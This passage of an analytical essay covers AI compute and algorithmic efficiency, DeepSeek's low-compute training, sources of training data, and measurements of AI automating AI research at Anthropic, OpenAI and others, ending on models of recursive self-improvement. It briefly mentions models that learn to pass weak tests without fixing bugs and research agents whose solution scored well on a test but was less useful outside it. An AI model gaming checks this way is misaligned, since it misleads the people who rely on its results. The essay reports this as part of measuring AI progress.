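| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | about 6× | 1–50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | Author's guess, all training | about 10× | 2–50× | 12 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (Scher's own guess, centred on 20×) | 7–10 months |

The last column is calculated from the efficiency growth rate. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a tenfold rise in efficiency to match the leader's present position. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, this takes log 10 / log g years, which is 2.1 years for g = 3 and 1.3 years for g = 6. The calculation assumes that the developer's compute stays the same and that it learns of every improvement immediately. If its compute also triples each year, the 2.1 years fall to about 1.1. In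 both cases, the leader will have advanced further by then.

All of these estimates could be badly wrong. The threefold figure wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good methods on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower. Several well-known figures cluster around three or four, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one describes the cost of running models and the others the cost of training them, so their agreement is weak evidence. A simpler comparison does support rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Using this exam, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

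### Who gains from better methods

If everyone receives the same improvements at the same time, a developer with little compute gets a better model, but so does its richer rival. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each actor gets more performance from the same budget. The paper measures efficiency as performance per dollar, which includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

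If a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, only the leader can develop a capability that needs 100. If both become ten times more efficient, the follower's 10 units do the work of 100, so it can develop the capability too. But the leader's 100 units now do the work of 1,000, so it keeps its ten-to-one advantage and is the first to reach more demanding capabilities.

The value of that ratio depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute made almost no difference and followers caught up. Other capabilities appear quite suddenly once a model passes some threshold, and the leader then has a monopoly until efficiency improvements let followers reach it too. In zero-sum contests such as high-speed trading, a small advantage can win most of the gains. Cyberattack and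 defence seem closer to trading than to digit recognition, which is one reason governments care about leads that ordinary customers would barely notice.

Pilz and colleagues assumed that each actor's spending stays constant and that everyone has the same methods. In reality, the biggest investors have raised their spending faster than the rest and keep some of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap between them and other actors. Access to models that others have built narrows it.

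### Improvements that only work at scale

The two-effects model also treats a better method as a fixed multiplier that helps a university as much as it helps OpenAI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small, modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The complete modern version was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7. Even with published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold, while the threefold yearly gain implies about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

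They attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, gives an advantage of 352 times. A further factor of 3.7 comes from switching to the Chinchilla law, which divides extra compute evenly between model size and data, from an earlier law that favoured size. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms may have contributed only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware.

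Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets. But their largest models had under 30 million weights, so they got their figure for 2023 by extrapolating a trend across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change that figure a lot. They also covered methods only up to 2023 and left out reasoning.

The finding matters more for universities and small companies than for the competition between the United States and China. Every serious developer already uses Transformers and the Chinchilla law, and a company that trains at 10<sup>24</sup> operations gets nearly all of the benefit. Between close rivals, a method with a steeper scaling curve makes the same ratio of compute produce a wider gap between models, because each extra chip improves performance more.

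*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an alternative reading of the same result, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were working towards large scale. If this is right, a developer who can't get more chips would look for different improvements and might find them.

### How much compute it takes to discover a method

A follower can copy published methods, but it has to make its own discoveries to get ahead or to replace methods that the leaders keep secret. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on a machine with only eight H100s. Among the innovations that used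 significant resources, however, the compute needed doubled every year.

The two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important took very different amounts of compute to develop. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger of the original Transformers on eight chips in three and a half days, while finding the Chinchilla law took hundreds of training runs. An average over 36 innovations is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the next important one will need.

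Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at larger scale. Reinforcement learning on reasoning would probably have failed with a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher limited to such models might have dropped the idea. And a list of methods that worked leaves out the failures, which used compute too. A shortage of chips probably slows discovery much less than it slows the training of large models, but some of the leaders' huge spending on experiments is useful.

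### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer making up for a shortage of compute. It released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, and several of its techniques work around that chip's slow connections or save arithmetic:

- V3 is a mixture of experts. Its 671 billion weights are divided into many groups, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only 37 billion weights take part in any one calculation.
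- The chips did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process and move.
- DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which hid much of the delay from the slow connections.
- A compressed record of the earlier text reduced the memory the model needs when it runs.

The last technique mainly makes inference cheaper. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits multi-query attention, an older method with the same purpose, with no gain in training efficiency, compared with a 10- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer at large scale. A measure of training efficiency therefore misses some of what DeepSeek achieved.

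DeepSeek's technical report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole training run, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours are plausible because they imply that each chip ran at a third of an H800's peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active weights takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over the reported 2.66 million hours of pre-training, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip.

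The price covers only V3's final training run, though it is often misread as the cost of developing the model. According to the same report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute, still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion.

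Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3, after a training run of about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. V3 used less than a tenth of that and did as well or better on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would only have doubled in five months. Much of the difference in compute therefore comes from Meta's choice of a compute-intensive design, which uses every weight for every token. This makes the comparison weaker evidence of how far DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose training compute isn't public.

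R1 started from V3's pre-trained weights. DeepSeek then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, rewarding answers that scored above the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. This method needs no second model to estimate how good each answer is, which saves memory and compute. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of R1-Zero, a preliminary version, from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost $294,000, again at $2 an hour and excluding the cost of V3.

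OpenAI had shown o1, the first prominent reasoning model, only four months before DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek caught up so quickly if efficiency improves severalfold each year, particularly if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of other models. DeepSeek may have benefited from timing as well. Reasoning training was new and still took little compute, so a company with few chips could do nearly as much of it as the leaders had.

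DeepSeek kept improving its models for nine months after V3 with little increase in training compute. Epoch estimates that V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, only about 15% more than V3. In the data that MIRI used, no other model had reached as high a score with so little training compute. But DeepSeek evidently did not think efficiency was a full substitute for compute. In its report on V3.2 that December, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and said it planned to scale up pre-training.

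### How much of the progress comes from data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the effect of better data, which, like better algorithms, lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the gain. He compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam questions. He adds that nobody measures the areas where Llama 2 is probably better, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008.

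To study pre-training, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known ways of building a model from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from different years. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, while newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could benefit from either one alone.

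These were small runs of at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, scored on fairly easy questions. Patel and Han warn that small models gain more from clean data because they have little capacity to spare for bad data, and that many design improvements are meant to make very large runs possible. Their result could therefore be reversed at the frontier. But they agree with Gundlach and colleagues that ordinary design improvements save little compute in small models. Better data is also a more plausible explanation of recent progress than scale, since models have kept improving while training compute grew little.

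### Which data gives an advantage

Public text gives nobody much of an advantage, because anyone can collect it from the web. Developers differ in how well they filter it, and the best public datasets are now made using programs trained to predict which pages will help a model. The internet also holds a limited amount of text, and filtering cannot add to it. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how, now that developers have used nearly all the open text, researchers who want to improve a model at a particular programming language or a niche of healthcare have to find or produce data for that field.

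Some training data is for sale. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to license News Corp's journalism in a deal reportedly worth over $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Google and OpenAI both bought access to Reddit's posts. Sellers often want more than one customer, so such licences raise the cost of competing without shutting out many large rivals.

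Data made by experts costs much more. Companies such as Surge AI, which has revenue of over $1 billion, hire people to write problems and model answers and to provide ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on various kinds of data, according to Epoch AI. A rival can pay the same experts, so it mostly needs money and to know what to ask for.

Developers can use compute to produce more training data by having a model generate it. This synthetic data might include poor web pages rewritten as clear explanations or thousands of variations on a problem. The training compute recorded for the new model often omits the compute used to generate the data, so some of the apparent gains in efficiency come from compute that was not counted. Patel and Han raise the usefulness of synthetic data as an open question because, without it, the supply of good text would limit pre-training.

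Reinforcement-learning tasks have become especially valuable since reasoning models appeared. A task consists of a problem, a place to work on it, and a way to check the result. For programming, that might be a copy of a real project with a bug in it and a set of hidden tests. The developer doesn't need anyone to write the solution, but a good checker is hard to make. If the tests are weak, the model learns to pass them without fixing the bug. The model also has to attempt each task many times, which takes compute, so a large collection of tasks is most valuable to a developer with plenty of chips.

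Records of how people use a product are the one kind of data that a rival can't simply buy or make. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, corrects it or gives up, the provider learns something about what works. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported in September 2025 that training on such reactions had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. More users should bring better data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The size of this effect for general models is unclear, because the companies that hold the records publish little about it, and many business customers forbid training on their work.

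How much these records matter depends on how models learn jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The paper predicts that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If the objection is right, whoever supplies the AI that people use at work will gain an advantage that chips alone can't overcome. That advantage will be smaller if models can learn most jobs from constructed tasks.

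### Kai-Fu Lee's prediction about China

The idea that data could decide the competition between states predates current models. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the big discoveries in deep learning had already been made and that the main task now was to apply them. He thought that beyond a certain level of computing power and engineering skill, the amount of data would be decisive. China had more internet users than any other country, and its apps recorded their payments, meals and journeys in great detail, so he expected it to catch up with the United States or overtake it in several areas.

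The argument was reasonable for the systems he had in mind. A program that recommends videos learns from what people watch, and a face-recognition program learns from faces, so the company with the most users or cameras has the most relevant data. ByteDance built one of the world's most successful recommendation systems this way.

Language models can't learn to write code or prove theorems from consumer records such as lunch orders, even a billion of them. The text that teaches these skills was mostly on the public web, much of it in English, and open to developers in both countries. A Chinese team built UltraFineWeb, the 2025 dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, largely by filtering that text. When public text ran short, developers turned to experts, synthetic data and constructed tasks, which depend more on money and compute than on population size.

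Lee also expected computing power to matter little beyond a threshold, but so far it has continued to matter. His company, 01.AI, which he founded in 2023 to build language models, had given up pre-training the largest ones by early 2025 and was selling products based on DeepSeek's. He was closer to the truth about expertise, since DeepSeek's engineers quickly mastered methods that American laboratories had pioneered. Data could still become the advantage he expected if it comes from records of how people use AI, but that advantage would go to the companies whose AI people use for difficult work, and having many app users wouldn't guarantee that kind of use.

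## How much does having AI help an organisation build more AI?

Better algorithms and data now come partly from AI itself, because companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data. Most evidence on how much this helps comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that these voluntary disclosures are patchy.

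### Which parts of the work AI does

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty AI R&D tasks in six phases and rates how far AI has automated each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a person does most of the work. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement.

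The table shows these phases alongside what two companies have disclosed about their own research in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Phase | What it includes | What AI does in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing questions, dividing up staff and chips | Very little; high-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write |
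| Design | Turning an idea into an experiment | Designs whole experiments if people choose the problem and the scoring |
| Build | Writing code, making datasets | Writes most of Anthropic's code |
| Run | Starting training runs, watching them, fixing faults | Finds and repairs many faults; a fast-growing use at OpenAI |
| Analyse | Interpreting results, deciding which to trust | Helps, but people judge which results to pursue |
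| Communicate | Reporting findings, giving feedback | Helps, and answers some technical questions that researchers once asked colleagues |

AI can save developers days of debugging. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a few lines of text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would expect a person to need two or three days.

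Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic looked through its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

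But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other occasions, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but no evidence that it is better than a researcher's.

### Compute sets the size of an AI workforce

The number of AI agents a company can use as researchers depends on its inference compute. If the chips it reserves for this work produce 100 million tokens a second and each agent uses 1,000, the company can run 100,000 agents at once. If a new method then doubles the efficiency of inference, the same chips can run 200,000.

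The number of agents depends partly on how fast each is assumed to work. At 50 tokens a second each, the original chips would support two million agents, but each would work a twentieth as fast. The useful work done per token matters more. A model that solves a problem in half as many tokens doubles the workforce, as twice the chips would. If a weaker model can't solve the problem at all, running more copies of it may not help much.

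As a rough estimate, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight, needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second to process 100 million tokens a second. Chips usually run well below their peak speed during inference. At a fifth of peak speed, this would take about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 6% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

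Real AI workforces are already large. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At OpenAI, agents in the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The 3.1 figure measures running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace.

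The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its prices, so it can give its researchers more AI labour for the same money than an outside laboratory that has to buy it.

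OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But its compute had grown a lot too, so agents probably explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI's researchers evidently have more experiments in mind than they have the compute to run. In August, as a security measure, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time. The following week, its reinforcement-learning teams allocated 59% fewer chips to Astra-class models, but they made up for about 85% of that decline by using more chips for other models.

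### What Anthropic has measured

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This count leaves out much experimental code and many short scripts, and Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when those are included. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar figure that they gave in 2025. The 80% figure is more useful because it comes with a stated method.

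In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

A better-controlled test measures how much a model can speed up training code. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

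These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so similar gains are unlikely in a real training run, where engineers have already removed most of the waste. The comparison between models is more informative because the test stays the same. In eleven months, Claude went from achieving slightly less than a skilled person does in half a day to achieving far more.

Anthropic has also let agents run a research project from start to finish. They studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between performance with the weak supervisor alone and performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, and the compute cost about $18,000, or some $22 an hour.

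That is cheap for research, and the agents designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents' solution scored well on the test but was less useful outside it, which is a risk whenever the score only approximates what the researchers want.

### How much of the work Claude leads

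Coding and optimisation are only part of AI R&D. To cover the rest, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale.

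Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, compared with less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none, whereas the machine in I. J. Good's argument would score 5 on every task. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor on its own, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has not begun.

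The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts as AI-led only when it reaches level 4, so if many tasks moved from just below that level to just above it, the index would jump even though each task had changed only a little. The ratings are also Claude's judgement of its own work. And the index doesn't identify which tasks hold up the others. If the remaining 74% includes the slowest steps, having AI lead a quarter of the work may speed up the whole by much less than a quarter.

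### Where OpenAI's agents still need help

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The company used an AI classifier to examine how its agents did on tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent fails without correction, a company can't leave thousands of copies running overnight, because each copy needs some of a researcher's attention.

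Less formal evidence also suggests that AI saves researchers time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems instead. Posts in a main channel for technical help also fell. Fixing infrastructure is tedious and delays a lot of research, so AI's help with it may be more valuable than its limited news coverage suggests.

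### Google's savings and what Chinese developers report

Google DeepMind provided an unusually concrete example in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for the next round. Google has used it on its own computing infrastructure:

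- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. For every million chips, that is like getting 7,000 more.
- A faster version of one operation used in training Gemini ran 23% faster than before, which cut total training time by 1%.

The second result shows how a large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. If making the operation 23% faster saved 1% of the training time, the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5%. Still, 1% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, and Google can keep the saving for itself.

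Chinese developers describe similar uses. MiniMax announced in March 2026 that its model M2.7 could handle 30–50% of the workflow of its reinforcement-learning team. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then searches the literature, prepares data, starts the experiment, monitors it and fixes bugs. The company also let M2.7 improve the software that surrounds a coding model, such as its instructions and tools. Over more than 100 rounds, M2.7 analysed failures, changed the software, tested the change and either kept or reversed it. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

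DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models describes a survey of 85 of its staff who used V4-Pro for coding. Asked if V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and 39% leaned towards yes. On 30 tasks taken from the company's own R&D, V4-Pro succeeded at 67%, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80% for the newer Opus 4.6. The difference between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 is four tasks, which is too small to mean much on its own.

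These figures also come from the companies themselves. MiniMax's 30–50% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26% because it covers one team and uses a looser definition. The figures do show that Chinese companies have working research agents of their own.

### Tests by outsiders

In the best-known independent test, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. They brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

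The trial measured ordinary software work with tools that are now far out of date, so it isn't a guide to what agents do for AI companies in late 2026. But it still shows that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them.

METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools. This time, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. The researchers concluded that they needed a different study design.

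In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

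Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have appeared since. But the outcome fits what the companies report. Agents do better when a program can score their attempts, as with the training code and AlphaEvolve, than when someone has to decide whether a finding is interesting or true.

### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code obviously doesn't mean eight times as much research, but it probably means some more. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much. (He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him.) His simplest model is

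U = M<sup>β</sup>

U is the factor by which a researcher's output rises, M the factor by which code output rises, and β the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher's output rises by √8 ≈ 2.8 times. The result depends heavily on β, since a coding share of 30% would give 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3.

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking or interpreting results. If every piece of code instead needed a fixed amount of other work, making coding instant would at most double the output of a researcher who spent half their time on it, because the other half of the work would remain. That researcher also could not have used eight times the code, so the large rise in code is evidence against such a strict limit. Kwa tried a range of assumptions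 between these extremes and still got between 2.75 and 2.91.

Other corrections lower the estimate. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than code on which a whole experiment depends, and allowing for this reduces the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they had AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which would make researchers about twice as productive as before.

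Staff also use coding agents to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a statistical analysis redone in full to check one number. After considering all of this, his best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. If AI also helps with their other work, the true figure is higher.

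Even so, researchers are only one input, and compute for experiments is another. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed-up of R&D = (speed-up of labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (increase in compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute held constant, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive speed up R&D by about 1.7 times. To double the pace, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive. These figures depend on estimated exponents. The next section covers models of whether such gains build on one another.

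Human review is a further source of delay. Anthropic reports that its engineers' review of agent-written code has become a bottleneck, and it now has a Claude reviewer check every proposed change. In a test on past incidents, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused trouble on the company's public website. This relieves the bottleneck, but people still have to find the bugs that the reviewer misses.

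### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct measure of feedback is whether a company's models improve faster than they used to. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In September, in its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, but the speed-up had become substantial. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5x. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7x in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

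METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives a higher estimate than the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined training data, compute records and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They tracked Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

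A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which METR describes as very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, very close to what Kwa's model and Greenblatt's rule predict. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent proof, since both estimates depend on information that Anthropic chose to share.

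Staff reported much larger gains. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, in informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model put their productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, a workforce 12 times as productive would have sped up R&D almost fourfold, about twice what METR measured. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial shows why.

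METR's own measurement could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train for, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. The comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow. For the overall acceleration, METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the decision but accepting that it made METR's work harder to verify. The redactions are also weak evidence that feedback gives an advantage, because a company has little reason to hide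 methods that its rivals couldn't use. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which gave it a reason to exaggerate what its AI can do, but its safety rules tie extra precautions to the pace of automated research, which gives it a reason to report less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's reassuring judgement of its February models rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR told KSL that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way at the time (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models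 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If Anthropic now works at 1.9 times its earlier pace, it makes about 11 months more progress each year than a rival still working at the earlier pace would. Its actual rivals also have research agents, but METR did not measure how much those agents speed them up.

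## Does the feedback compound, or does it run into limits?

Anthropic's models may now be improving almost twice as fast as they used to, but that doesn't necessarily mean progress will keep accelerating. If AI doubles researchers' productivity but raises it no further, progress speeds up once, then slows as the remaining problems get harder. For the feedback to compound, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

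*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, separates several ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes one of its inputs, which is true of most technologies. AI R&D is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. What people usually mean by the term is closer to self-sustaining acceleration.

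I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The economists disagree, because even fully automated research can slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

### How the standard model works

Economists originally developed the standard model to study innovation in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

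growth rate of A = E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. E is effective research labour, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

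As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace of progress, as has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA, and the formula becomes:

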